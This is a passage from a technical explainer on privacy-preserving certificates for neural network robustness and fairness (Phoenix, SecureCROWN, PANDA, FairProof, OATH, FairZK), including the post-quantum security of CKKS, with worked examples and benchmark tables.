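where k is the rank, the number of ring components that a scheme combines, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank the time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential function. If the exponent were simply log₂ n, doubling n from 2¹⁶ to 2¹⁷ would raise the cost from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁸⁹ operations. The exponent of an exponential attack would double.

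These figures only illustrate the growth, because the constants they leave out are enormous. The smallest versions of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, for which the same simplified formula gives 2⁶⁴. CIRG estimates that attacking them would actually take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

The growth with n matters more for homomorphic encryption than for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which keep n at 256 and increase the rank to reach higher security levels. CKKS keeps the rank low and increases N, so Phoenix's N is 512 times the n in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Designers of homomorphic encryption therefore rely on increasing N, which now adds much less quantum security than they expected.

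Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack needs extremely large rings, while the standards use sizes of only 256 to 1,024. This common reassurance doesn't automatically extend to Phoenix, whose ring has a size of 131,072. Ryan adds that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Phoenix's modulus has 2,700 bits, compared with 12 for ML-KEM.

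CIRG's resource estimates cover only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and nobody appears to have published one for the parameters used in homomorphic encryption. It is therefore unclear whether the attack is practical against CKKS, and how well Phoenix's ciphertexts would withstand a large quantum computer.

Experts also describe the attack's theoretical significance differently. Shortly before the paper's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the attack was impractical. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson says that the attack's running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. The effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth. Read literally, Phoenix's privacy theorem still holds, because it concerns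 polynomial-time attackers and a quasi-polynomial attack is slower than that. But choosing secure parameters requires knowing the actual running time of the best attack, which the theorem does not provide.

#### Attacks with ordinary computers

Anthropic's algorithm gives ordinary computers no advantage, but a separate line of work does, at least in theory. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, derives a non-quantum attack on some forms of Ring-LWE from a theorem about tensor networks. The exponent of its running time is smaller than an exponential attack's only by a factor that grows like the square root of a logarithm. The text states explicitly that it does not claim a practical attack.

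In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the post-quantum standards, so they give no new reason to doubt CKKS.

None of these attacks is practical today, but a scan can remain sensitive for decades. The company or an eavesdropper could store the ciphertext until better attacks or quantum computers exist. CIRG encourages users of the new standards to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A hospital can do this for the connection by encrypting its upload again with a different kind of scheme. That would protect the scan from an eavesdropper but not from the company, which must remove the outer layer before it can compute on the CKKS ciphertext inside.

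## Robustness certificates for a hidden model in SecureCROWN and PANDA

Phoenix hides the model only by keeping it on the server. Two other systems protect the model's weights with cryptography and calculate the certificate from those weights instead of counting votes. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, in which the model's owner and the data's owner calculate the certificate together by two-party computation. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, in which the model's owner calculates the certificate alone and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. Both systems build on CROWN, a 2018 method that normally requires full access to the network and the input.

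### How CROWN bounds a network with straight lines

CROWN calculates a lower bound on the gap between the logit of the predicted class and the logit of a rival class for all inputs within the radius. If the bound is positive for every rival, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Both SecureCROWN and PANDA measure changes with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value, so a radius of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once.

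Weighted sums are easy to bound. For example, x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is as low and x₂ as high as the radius permits. ReLU is harder because it bends at zero, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. The lines only have to be valid over the range of values, from l to u, that the neuron's weighted sum z can take:

- If l is at least 0, ReLU changes nothing, and both lines are simply z.
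- If u is at most 0, the output is always 0, and so are both lines.
- If the range includes zero, the upper line connects ReLU's values at l and u, which gives it a slope of u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

SecureCROWN gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, while PANDA uses a slope of 0 or 1. α-CROWN, the verifier that Kern and colleagues use to find proven ranges, can use any slope from 0 to 1.

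A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show the method. Its neurons compute z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂, and its logits are

A = ReLU(z₂) and B = ReLU(z₁) + 0.1.

For the input (0.6, 0.4), A is 1.0 and B is 0.3, so the network predicts class A. CROWN checks whether this prediction survives when each input changes by up to 0.2:

1. **Find the ranges.** Each sum can move by up to 0.4, so z₁ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and z₂ between 0.6 and 1.4.
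2. **Draw the lines.** z₂ is always positive, so ReLU(z₂) = z₂. For z₁, the upper line rises from 0 at −0.2 to 0.6 at 0.6, which makes it 0.75z₁ + 0.15.
3. **Carry the bound back to the input.** A large B is bad for class A, so CROWN replaces ReLU(z₁) with its upper line. The gap A − B is then at least z₂ − (0.75z₁ + 0.15) − 0.1, which equals 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.25.
4. **Insert the worst input.** Both coefficients are positive, so the expression is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.2.

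The bound is positive, so the prediction is certified. The ranges from step 1 alone would not certify it, because they allow A to be as low as 0.6 and B as high as 0.7, which gives a bound of −0.1. But A = 0.6 requires x₁ = 0.4 and B = 0.7 requires x₁ = 0.8, so the two cannot occur together. Carrying the bound back to the input accounts for such dependencies between A and B.

In a deeper network, CROWN works forward one layer at a time and carries the bounds for each layer back to the input. With m layers of n neurons, computing time grows in proportion to m²n³.

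The lines can make CROWN's bound lower than the true smallest gap. In the example, the bound is 0.2, but the true smallest gap is 0.3. At a radius of 0.3, the bound falls to −0.1 while the true smallest gap is still 0.1, so CROWN returns "unknown" for a stable prediction. Exact methods avoid this, but the problem they solve is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so they can take impractically long.

Unlike a Phoenix certificate, a CROWN certificate involves no noise and no statistical test, so in exact arithmetic it is never false. It also applies to the original network, not a smoothed version of it.

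### SecureCROWN: calculating the bounds together

In SecureCROWN, both sides know the network's architecture. The company contributes its weights, and the hospital contributes the scan, the radius, and the pair of classes to compare. The hospital learns the lower bound on the gap between those two classes, and the company learns nothing.

#### Arithmetic on shares

The two sides split every secret number into random shares. For example, working modulo 100, the company could share the weight 7 by keeping 62 and sending the hospital 45. The shares add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100, but either share alone reveals nothing about the weight. The hospital shares its pixels in the same way. SecureCROWN actually works modulo 2⁶⁴ and keeps 26 binary digits after the point.

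To add two secret numbers, each side adds its own shares. Multiplication needs help from a dealer, who gives the two sides shares of random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply x and y, the two sides reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which is safe because a and b are random and unknown to both. They then use

xy = c + (y − b)a + (x − a)b + (x − a)(y − b).

With x = 7, y = 5, a = 3 and b = 9, this is 27 − 12 + 36 − 16 = 35. Each side evaluates the formula on its shares of a, b and c and gets a share of 35. Unlike in CKKS, multiplications use up no levels, but each one requires an exchange of messages.

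#### Replacing branches with arithmetic

CROWN has to know which of the three ReLU cases applies to each neuron. The company and the hospital cannot look, because the ranges are secret. Song and colleagues replace the three cases with one formula:

slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001).

For z₁ in the example, this gives 0.6/0.8001, or 0.7499. For z₂ it gives 0.9999, and for a neuron that is always negative it gives 0. The constant 0.0001 prevents division by zero.

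CROWN also chooses between the upper and the lower line according to the sign of each coefficient. For this choice, the system adds −ReLU(−a) · ReLU(−l) to the lower bound, where a is the neuron's coefficient times the slope. The term is 0 if a is positive. For z₁, a is −0.75 and l is −0.2, so the term is −0.15, the amount subtracted in step 3.

Each ReLU in these formulas contains a comparison with zero. For each comparison, the dealer prepares one key for each side. Both sides apply their keys to a masked version of the number, and their results add up to the answer, though neither result reveals it alone. Because every neuron goes through the same operations, the system can process a whole layer at once.

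#### Dividing accurately

To divide, the system multiplies by a reciprocal, which it first estimates from a table. A Newton-Raphson step then improves the estimate w of 1/d:

new w = w(2 − dw).

If d is 0.8, the correct reciprocal is 1.25. One step changes an estimate of 1.2 to 1.2 × (2 − 0.8 × 1.2) = 1.248, which reduces the error from 4% to 0.16%. Each step squares the relative error, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits. The table gives about 13 correct binary digits, and one step raises this to the 26 that SecureCROWN keeps. This accuracy matters because the slopes are multiplied together through many layers, and the certificate depends on the sign of the final result.

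#### Results

Song and colleagues tested eight fully connected ReLU networks. For each, they sampled 100 test images and kept those the network classified correctly. The table shows six of the networks, with weight counts calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Weights | Radius | Images certified | Data exchanged | Preprocessing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, width 20 | 16,000 | 0.015 | 99 of 99 | 0.8 MB | 39 MB |
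| MNIST, 3 layers, width 256 | 270,000 | 0.015 | 49 of 100 | 32 MB | 1.6 GB |
| MNIST, 5 layers, width 256 | 400,000 | 0.015 | 50 of 100 | 113 MB | 5.7 GB |
| MNIST, 7 layers, width 256 | 530,000 | 0.015 | 30 of 99 | 239 MB | 11.9 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, width 100 | 340,000 | 0.002 | 24 of 45 | 86 MB | 4.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers, width 200 | 940,000 | 0.001 | 28 of 52 | 604 MB | 31.1 GB |

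SecureCROWN's decisions matched those of plaintext CROWN for every image at every radius tested. For certified images, its bounds differed from the plaintext bounds by at most 0.17% on average. The largest average difference was 9%, for the seven-layer network at a radius of 0.1, where both methods returned "unknown" for every image.

The joint calculation took between 0.1 and 200.5 seconds on four processor threads. For the largest network, it took 151 seconds on a fast local connection and up to 200 on a simulated long-distance one. That network's ten layers require about 300 rounds of messages by the paper's formula, so connection delays matter more than bandwidth.

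These times exclude the dealer's preprocessing, which took 71 seconds for the largest network. The dealer can preprocess before anyone chooses an input, but each query uses up new preprocessing data. Each query also compares only one pair of classes, so a full certificate for ten classes needs nine queries. If the hospital ran them separately on the largest network, they would use about 280 gigabytes of preprocessing data. A modified protocol could reuse the bounds for the hidden layers across queries, because those bounds do not depend on the rival class.

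Larger image networks would need a different way to handle convolutions. Song and colleagues estimate that extending the method directly to ResNet-18 would require exchanging terabytes of data.

#### What could go wrong

The constant 0.0001 slightly lowers the slopes, so an upper line can fall just below ReLU. At z₂ = 1.4, for example, the line gives 1.3999. If the true bound is just below zero, this error or rounding could make the computed bound positive and produce a false certificate. Song and colleagues saw no decisions change even with a constant a thousand times larger, but they leave a provably sound version to future work. The hospital could require a bound well above zero, although the margin it needs depends on weights it cannot see.

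The privacy proof assumes that both sides are semi-honest and that the dealer does not collude with either. A dishonest company could easily inflate the reported bound, because adding 0.5 to the share it sends the hospital in the last step raises the bound by 0.5. Authentication codes on the shares could expose such changes. With general-purpose software, this kind of protection increased the time for the five-layer MNIST network from 183 to 586 seconds, and the communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN's specialized protocol took 4.3 seconds without the protection, so a specialized version with it might also be much faster. Even with this protection, the company could enter the weights of a more stable network than the one it uses for diagnoses.

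The hospital can also learn more than a certificate, because when the radius is almost zero, the bound is almost equal to the gap between the two logits. The company cannot see the radius, so the hospital could collect precise logit gaps and use them to copy the model. The privacy proof does not rule this out, because the bound is the agreed output in the proof.

### PANDA: proving the bounds afterwards

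PANDA is meant for a company that has to convince someone who may not trust it, such as an auditor. The input, the radius, the architecture and the claimed result are public, and only the weights are secret. The company runs CROWN on the input without encryption, so PANDA cannot keep a patient's scan from the company, but it could work well for an audit on public test images.

The procedure has three stages:

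1. **Commit.** The company runs CROWN with rounded numbers. It then publishes commitments that fix its weights and all the intermediate results, including the ranges, the lines and the coefficients carried back to the input.
2. **Prove.** The company proves that the committed values fit together. Every matrix product must be correct, every pair of lines must enclose its activation function, every rounding must follow the rules, and the final bound must support the claim.
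3. **Check.** The verifier works out from the public architecture which proofs are required. It rejects the certificate if any are missing, and otherwise checks each one against the commitments.

Checking a line is easier than finding one, so the proof does not have to repeat the search for good lines. For z₁ in the example, the company proves that the upper line gives 0 at −0.2 and 0.6 at 0.6. This is enough because, between two of its points, ReLU never rises above the line that connects them. For the lower line, the company proves that it passes through the origin and that its slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, which means a is 0 or 1.

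#### Four points for curved activations

PANDA also supports sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped activation functions. A line can be above such a curve at both ends of the range but cross it in between, so checking only the ends is not enough. The line's height minus the curve's is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has at most two points with a given slope, so it is enough to check those points and the two ends.

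A point of equal slope may fall outside the range, where it does not matter if the line is on the wrong side. But revealing that a point lies outside would leak information about the range, and so about the weights. For the upper line h, Zhong and colleagues solve this with a product. If z is the right-hand point of equal slope, the company proves that

(u − z)(h(z) − tanh(z)) ≥ 0.

Suppose the range runs from −1.5 to 0.2. The line connecting the ends of the curve has the same slope as tanh at z = 0.68, which is outside the range. The line is 0.08 below the curve there. Both factors are negative, so the product is positive and the check passes. If z were inside the range, the first factor would be positive, and the check would pass only if the line were on or above the curve at z. The verifier learns only that the product is not negative.

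#### Results

Zhong and colleagues ran each test on a single processor core.

| Network | Activation | Weights | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, width 20 | ReLU | 16,000 | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| MNIST, 3 layers, width 1,024 | ReLU | 1.9 million | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| MNIST, 4 layers, width 1,024 | ReLU | 2.9 million | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
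| MNIST, 4 layers, width 1,024 | Sigmoid | 2.9 million | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| MNIST, 4 layers, width 1,024 | Tanh | 2.9 million | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The proof for the largest ReLU network takes about 500 times as long as running CROWN alone, which takes 0.44 seconds. Proofs for small networks consist mostly of fixed work on lookup tables, which the company uses to prove ReLU values and inequalities. The proof for a network with over 180 times as many weights therefore takes only ten times as long.

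PANDA certified every claim that CROWN had certified, but these were evidently easy cases, since CROWN had certified between 93 and 100 claims for every MNIST network. Rounding changed the final bounds for the MNIST networks by up to 6.3% on average, with the largest change for tanh. Differences of that size could change a decision near the limit of what CROWN can certify.

The tested program uses simpler versions of the proofs that are not zero-knowledge, so it does not protect the weights. Zhong and colleagues warn against using it for confidential models and expect full protection to increase proving time by only a small constant factor. They also have not proved that the rounding is safe, so an accepted proof shows that the company followed the rounded procedure but does not guarantee that the network is robust. They describe a concurrent system, Azkaban, that guarantees safe rounding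 but has slower and much larger proofs.

*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* proves the results of running the network with verifiable randomness instead of using exact verification. This is closer to smoothing, but it lacks smoothing's theorem, so random tests can miss a rare input that changes the prediction.

### Comparing encryption, joint computation and proofs

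| | Phoenix | SecureCROWN | PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | FHE | Two-party computation | Zero-knowledge proofs |
| Who sees the input | Client | Client | Everyone |
| Who sees the weights | Company | Company | Company |
| What hides the weights | They stay on the server | Secret shares | Commitments and proofs (in the full design) |
| What the client or verifier learns | Class and vote margin | Lower bound on one logit gap | Whether the proof of the claim is valid |
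| Catches a cheating company | No | No | Yes, for the committed model |
| Communication | One message each way | About 300 rounds for ten layers | One proof that anyone can check |
| Largest network tested | 0.4 million weights | 0.9 million weights | 2.9 million weights |
| Certificate | Statistical, for the smoothed classifier | Deterministic, apart from numerical errors | Deterministic, apart from rounding |

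PANDA can handle larger networks mainly because the company works on unencrypted data and proves the result afterwards. Phoenix's server could in principle run CROWN under FHE, since it knows the weights, but it would have to approximate comparisons and divisions of encrypted numbers in every hidden layer. Two-party computation handles those operations more easily, but both sides have to stay online.

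No system in the table both hides the input from the company and detects cheating by the company. A hospital with a confidential scan has to use Phoenix or SecureCROWN and trust the company to follow the protocol. An auditor with public test cases can use PANDA, which ties each certificate to a committed model. The auditor still needs evidence that the company uses the same model for its customers, and the company could publish only the favorable certificates.

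For a single image, a CROWN bound well above zero is stronger evidence than a Phoenix certificate. The CROWN bound holds for that image even if someone has tampered with the image, whereas Phoenix's total error bound is an average over typical images. The numerical errors in SecureCROWN and PANDA matter mainly when the bound is close to zero.

#### Why the running times are not comparable

The running times of Phoenix, SecureCROWN and PANDA are not directly comparable. Phoenix takes 15 minutes for an MNIST image on a 64-core machine, including the prediction and a comparison of all ten classes. SecureCROWN's times are for four threads and one pair of classes, and exclude the preprocessing and the prediction. PANDA's are for one core, with a public input and without the zero-knowledge protection. SecureCROWN and PANDA were both tested on a two-layer MNIST network of width 20, but SecureCROWN's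 0.1 seconds and PANDA's 23 seconds are for different guarantees. This problem is common in the field. In an abstract listed in IACR's *All papers in 2026* (2026), Das, Azad and Saxena report on 62 systems for private inference with Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, they found only one that was directly comparable.

The radii also use different norms. Phoenix's radius of 0.34 for MNIST is in the ℓ₂ norm, while the radius of 0.015 in SecureCROWN's tests is in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.34 covers a change of 0.3 to a single pixel, which an ℓ∞ radius of 0.015 does not. But it doesn't cover every change of 0.015 per pixel, because changing all 784 pixels by that amount gives an ℓ₂ distance of 0.015 × √784 = 0.42. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both systems, Phoenix's certificate also guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.34/28,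 or about 0.012, which is only slightly below SecureCROWN's 0.015. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.015 guarantees an ℓ₂ radius of only 0.015, far below Phoenix's 0.34.

Phoenix certified 86% of MNIST predictions at its radius, and SecureCROWN certified about half of the correctly classified images for the five-layer network. Jovanović and colleagues trained Phoenix's network on noisy images to make it stable, while Song and colleagues tested SecureCROWN on existing benchmark networks, so these results do not show that Phoenix's smoothing is the better method.

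## FairProof's fairness certificates for a hidden model

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets a bank prove to a loan applicant that its hidden model treats similar people alike. With each decision, the applicant gets a fairness certificate and a zero-knowledge proof that the bank calculated the certificate correctly from a model it had committed to beforehand. The system is meant for companies that cannot publish their models and customers who distrust those companies. The bank reads the application unencrypted, so the cryptography protects only the model.

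### A distance instead of a yes or no

The certificate is a number, ε. Let u be the applicant's ordinary attributes, such as income, and s the sensitive ones, such as sex. The model f is individually fair to this applicant within ε if

f(u′, s′) = f(u, s) for every s′ and every u′ with ‖u′ − u‖ ≤ ε.

Everyone whose ordinary attributes are close enough to the applicant's must get the same decision as the applicant, whatever their sex. Yadav and colleagues standardize the attributes, so a distance of 1 corresponds to a difference of one standard deviation in a single attribute. Phoenix tests whether a prediction meets a fixed threshold, whereas FairProof reports the largest distance within which it can prove that the decision stays the same.

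To cover every sensitive value, the bank sets the applicant's sex to female, finds the distance to the nearest decision boundary, repeats the search for male, and reports the smaller distance. Two sexes and five ethnic groups would require ten searches, one for each combination.

### Searching for the nearest decision boundary

FairProof handles fully connected ReLU networks. Each neuron is either on or off, and as long as no neuron switches, the logits are linear functions of the input. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides called facets. Crossing a facet switches one neuron. An earlier algorithm, GeoCert, starts in the region that contains the applicant's input and works outwards, always taking the nearest facet next.

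The small network used above to explain CROWN shows how this works. Its logits are A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, and the input is (0.6, 0.4).

1. Both neurons are on, so A − B = 2x₂ − 0.1. The region's sides are the lines x₁ = x₂, at a distance of 0.14, and x₁ = −x₂, at 0.71. The decision boundary, where A equals B, is the line x₂ = 0.05, at 0.35.
2. The line x₁ = x₂ is nearest. It is not a decision boundary, so the search crosses it. On the other side, the neuron for x₁ − x₂ is off and A − B = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which puts another piece of the decision boundary at a distance of 0.64.
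3. The nearest line left is the decision boundary at 0.35. The search stops, and ε is 0.35.

GeoCert normally calculates the exact distance to each facet. This requires solving an optimization problem, because a facet is only part of the plane it lies on, and proving the solution would take a lot of computation. FairProof instead uses the distance to the whole plane, which is |b − a · x| / ‖a‖ for the plane a · x = b. The closest point of the plane may lie outside the facet, so this distance can be too small but never too large. In step 2, for example, the distance to the plane is 0.64, while the exact distance to the facet is 0.65. The certificate can therefore understate ε but not overstate it.

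### What the bank proves

Before serving customers, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights. It also computes all the regions and picks a representative point in each region and on each facet. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but the bank does this work only once.

For each application, the bank runs the search without any cryptography and then proves that:

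- the starting region contains the applicant's record and follows from the committed weights
- each distance agrees with the formula
- each new region differs from the previous one in exactly one neuron and shares the crossed facet with it
- the last facet is a decision boundary and the earlier ones are not, which the bank shows by comparing the logits at the representative points
- each facet was the nearest of those still waiting
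- ε is no larger than the smallest distance found for any sensitive value
- the decision is the class with the largest logit.

The proof leaves out regions that the search never reached. Proof systems have no built-in support for data structures like GeoCert's sorted queue of facets, so the proof instead compares the chosen distance with all the others. The bank can prove some of the work on neighbouring regions and boundaries in advance, because it depends only on the weights.

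Yadav and colleagues show that the applicant learns nothing about the weights beyond what the decision, ε and the number of facets crossed reveal. But ε is close to the distance from the applicant to the decision boundary, so, like Phoenix's vote margin, it could help a client copy the model.

### A missing comparison

FairProof's published algorithm measures the distance to the decision boundary for each sensitive value but fails to check that the decisions for those values agree.

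Suppose a model approves an applicant when x + 4s is above 2, where x is standardized income and s is 0 for women and 1 for men. At average income (x = 0), the model refuses women and approves men. The boundary is at x = 2 for women and x = −2 for men. Both distances are 2, so the algorithm issues a fairness certificate with a large value, ε = 2. But no value of ε is valid here under the definition above, because the model's decision changes with the applicant's sex.

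The theorem that ε is always a safe lower bound therefore needs an extra condition. A simple fix is for the bank to prove the prediction once for each sensitive value and show that all the predictions match.

### Proving times and fairness scores

Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on three datasets. They used gender as the sensitive attribute for Adult and for Default Credit, a dataset on loan defaults. For German Credit, a dataset on loan applications, they used foreign-worker status. The reported times are averages over 100 random test records, measured on an Intel i9 processor without parallel computation.

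| Dataset | Neurons in the hidden layers | Facets crossed | Proving time per query | Proving time in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 and 4 | 13 | 1.2 min | 0.7 min |
| German Credit | 4 and 2 | 40 | 4.9 min | 3.6 min |
| Default Credit | 2 and 4 | 25 | 2.1 min | 1.1 min |
| Default Credit | 4 and 2 | 28 | 3.5 min | 2.3 min |
| Adult | 4 and 2 | 41 | 3.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 38 | 3.9 min | 1.3 min |

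The customer can check a proof in seconds, and for the fastest German Credit network the proof is only 43.5 kilobytes. Proving time depends mainly on how many facets the search crosses, and the boundary checks take the largest share. The largest network tested has just ten hidden neurons. Yadav and colleagues accept that the method may be impractical for very large models and suggest verifying only their final layers.

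FairProof tests whether ε separates fairer from less fair models by comparing networks trained with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights meant to reduce overfitting. Earlier research had found that models that overfit tend to be less fair, so the paper treats the networks with weight decay as the fairer ones. Those networks consistently had higher values of ε.

This is weak evidence that ε detects discrimination, because the experiment did not measure discrimination in any other way. Weight decay also makes a network's output smoother, which could move the boundary away from most people regardless of how the network uses gender.

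### What the proof does not cover

The proof shows that the bank calculated the certificate correctly, but someone else has to judge whether the definition of fairness it used is adequate. The proof is still valid if the bank lists sex as sensitive but not ethnicity, or if an ordinary attribute, such as postcode, is a proxy for ethnicity. Yadav and colleagues expect a domain expert to supply the similarity measure. They also set no minimum for ε, so an applicant can receive a valid certificate with ε = 0.01, which guarantees almost nothing.

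The proof shows that the bank used the committed model, but customers also have to know they all have the same commitment. A bank that gave two groups different commitments could use a different model for each, and every proof would still pass. Publishing the commitment in one place prevents this. Yadav and colleagues leave the implementation of commitments to earlier work.

### Comparison with Phoenix

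Phoenix's network for the Adult data leaves out categorical attributes such as race and sex. FairProof is designed around such attributes and, with the missing comparison added, shows whether the decision would have been different for someone of another sex. Phoenix is more flexible with numerical attributes because a regulator can set a separate threshold for each, while FairProof gives them all equal weight after standardization.

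A dishonest bank could send a Phoenix client an invented certificate, whereas FairProof's proof lets the client detect a wrong calculation or a switch to another model. FairProof also certifies the network itself, without adding noise or taking a vote. Phoenix certifies a smoothed classifier, with an error bound that holds only on average.

Phoenix protects the applicant's privacy better than FairProof does. It keeps the applicant's record encrypted on the server, whereas a bank using FairProof reads the whole record, including the sensitive attributes. Anyone who checks FairProof's proof also needs the record, so an applicant who wants to show the certificate to a journalist or a court has to disclose it to them.

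### Later proofs of fairness

#### Faster proofs for individuals

PANDA, the system for robustness proofs described above, avoids FairProof's exponential search by using CROWN's straight-line bounds. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison on FairProof's larger Adult network, PANDA produced a proof in 34.9 seconds, about half the time FairProof needed. FairProof's proof was faster to check and smaller than PANDA's, which was 4 megabytes.

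The comparison used a single query and a version of PANDA without the zero-knowledge protection. Rounding also changed PANDA's final bound by 12.6% on this network, far more than on the others. PANDA's main advantage is that it can handle larger networks, since FairProof could not run on even the smallest MNIST network.

PANDA proves that a model predicts one named class throughout a given region. A bank could repeat this proof for every sensitive value, naming the same class each time, which would also close the gap in FairProof's algorithm.

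#### Auditing groups of customers

Four minutes of proving per customer is too slow for a busy service. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, which appeared at a conference in 2025 under a new title, move the proofs to a later audit and certify group fairness instead. The procedure has three phases:

1. The company commits to its model and proves that, on a calibration dataset, the rates of favourable decisions for two groups differ by no more than a public limit.
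2. It answers customers without a proof. Each customer sends the auditor a cryptographic hash of the query and the answer, which fixes both without revealing them.
3. The company proves to the auditor that the groups' rates also stayed within the limit for real customers, and that a random sample of the answers came from the committed model.

The customer-facing part of OATH takes 0.23 seconds, compared with 236 seconds for FairProof. The audit adds an average of 0.0058 seconds per query for a network of FairProof's size and 9.7 seconds for one with 42.5 million parameters. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that OATH reduces the number of answers to prove from one million to 7,600. If 0.1% of all answers were false, a random sample of that size would miss all of them in about one audit in 2,000.

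The auditor sees neither the model nor the queries, but the company still sees the queries. Franzese and colleagues also assume that the company, auditor and customers do not collude and that nobody creates fake customers.

OATH's guarantee of group fairness can conflict with FairProof's guarantee of individual fairness. The company may give each group its own cutoff score to equalize the groups' rates. A man and a woman with the same score between the two cutoffs then get different decisions, which violates individual fairness if they differ only in sex.

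#### Fairness scores from the weights alone

FairZK avoids running the model on anyone's data. It calculates an upper bound on the difference between two groups' average predictions from the weights and a few public statistics, such as census averages. For logistic regression with weights w, the bound is

0.25 · |w · δ| + 0.5 · (|w| · Δ),

where δ lists the differences between the groups' average attributes and Δ lists the furthest that anyone's attributes lie from their own group's average. The factor 0.25 is the steepest slope of the sigmoid function that turns the score into a probability.

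For neural networks, the bound also depends on the spectral norm of each weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The company computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of W · Wᵀ outside the proof and proves that they match the matrix. It also proves that the eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, up to small rounding errors, so that it cannot leave out the largest eigenvalue. Generating a proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds on one core of a laptop. The proof was about 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check.

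The method's weakness is that its bound can be too loose to rule anything out. For example, with one attribute, a weight of 1, group averages 0.4 apart and everyone within 3 of their own group's average, the formula gives 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, but two average probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the bound as a relative score for comparing models of the same design.

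Even for that purpose, the score is a rough guide. The three neural networks for Adult had measured gaps between men and women of 13.8, 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points, and their scores were 98.4, 57.0 and 54.8 respectively. The last two scores are almost the same, although one gap is about 14 times the other.

#### From an audit to real customers

A proof about test data may also fail to describe how a model treats customers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company which knows the audit data before committing to its model can train one that passes the audit but behaves very differently on new data. The paper examines nine certification schemes and finds six at least partly vulnerable. FairProof and OATH are among the three that resist the attack, and both keep checking the model after deployment, but their guarantees cover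 only the data and queries they have checked. To cover other customers, the paper recommends that the company commit to its model first and that the auditor then draw a fresh test sample large enough to support a statistical guarantee.
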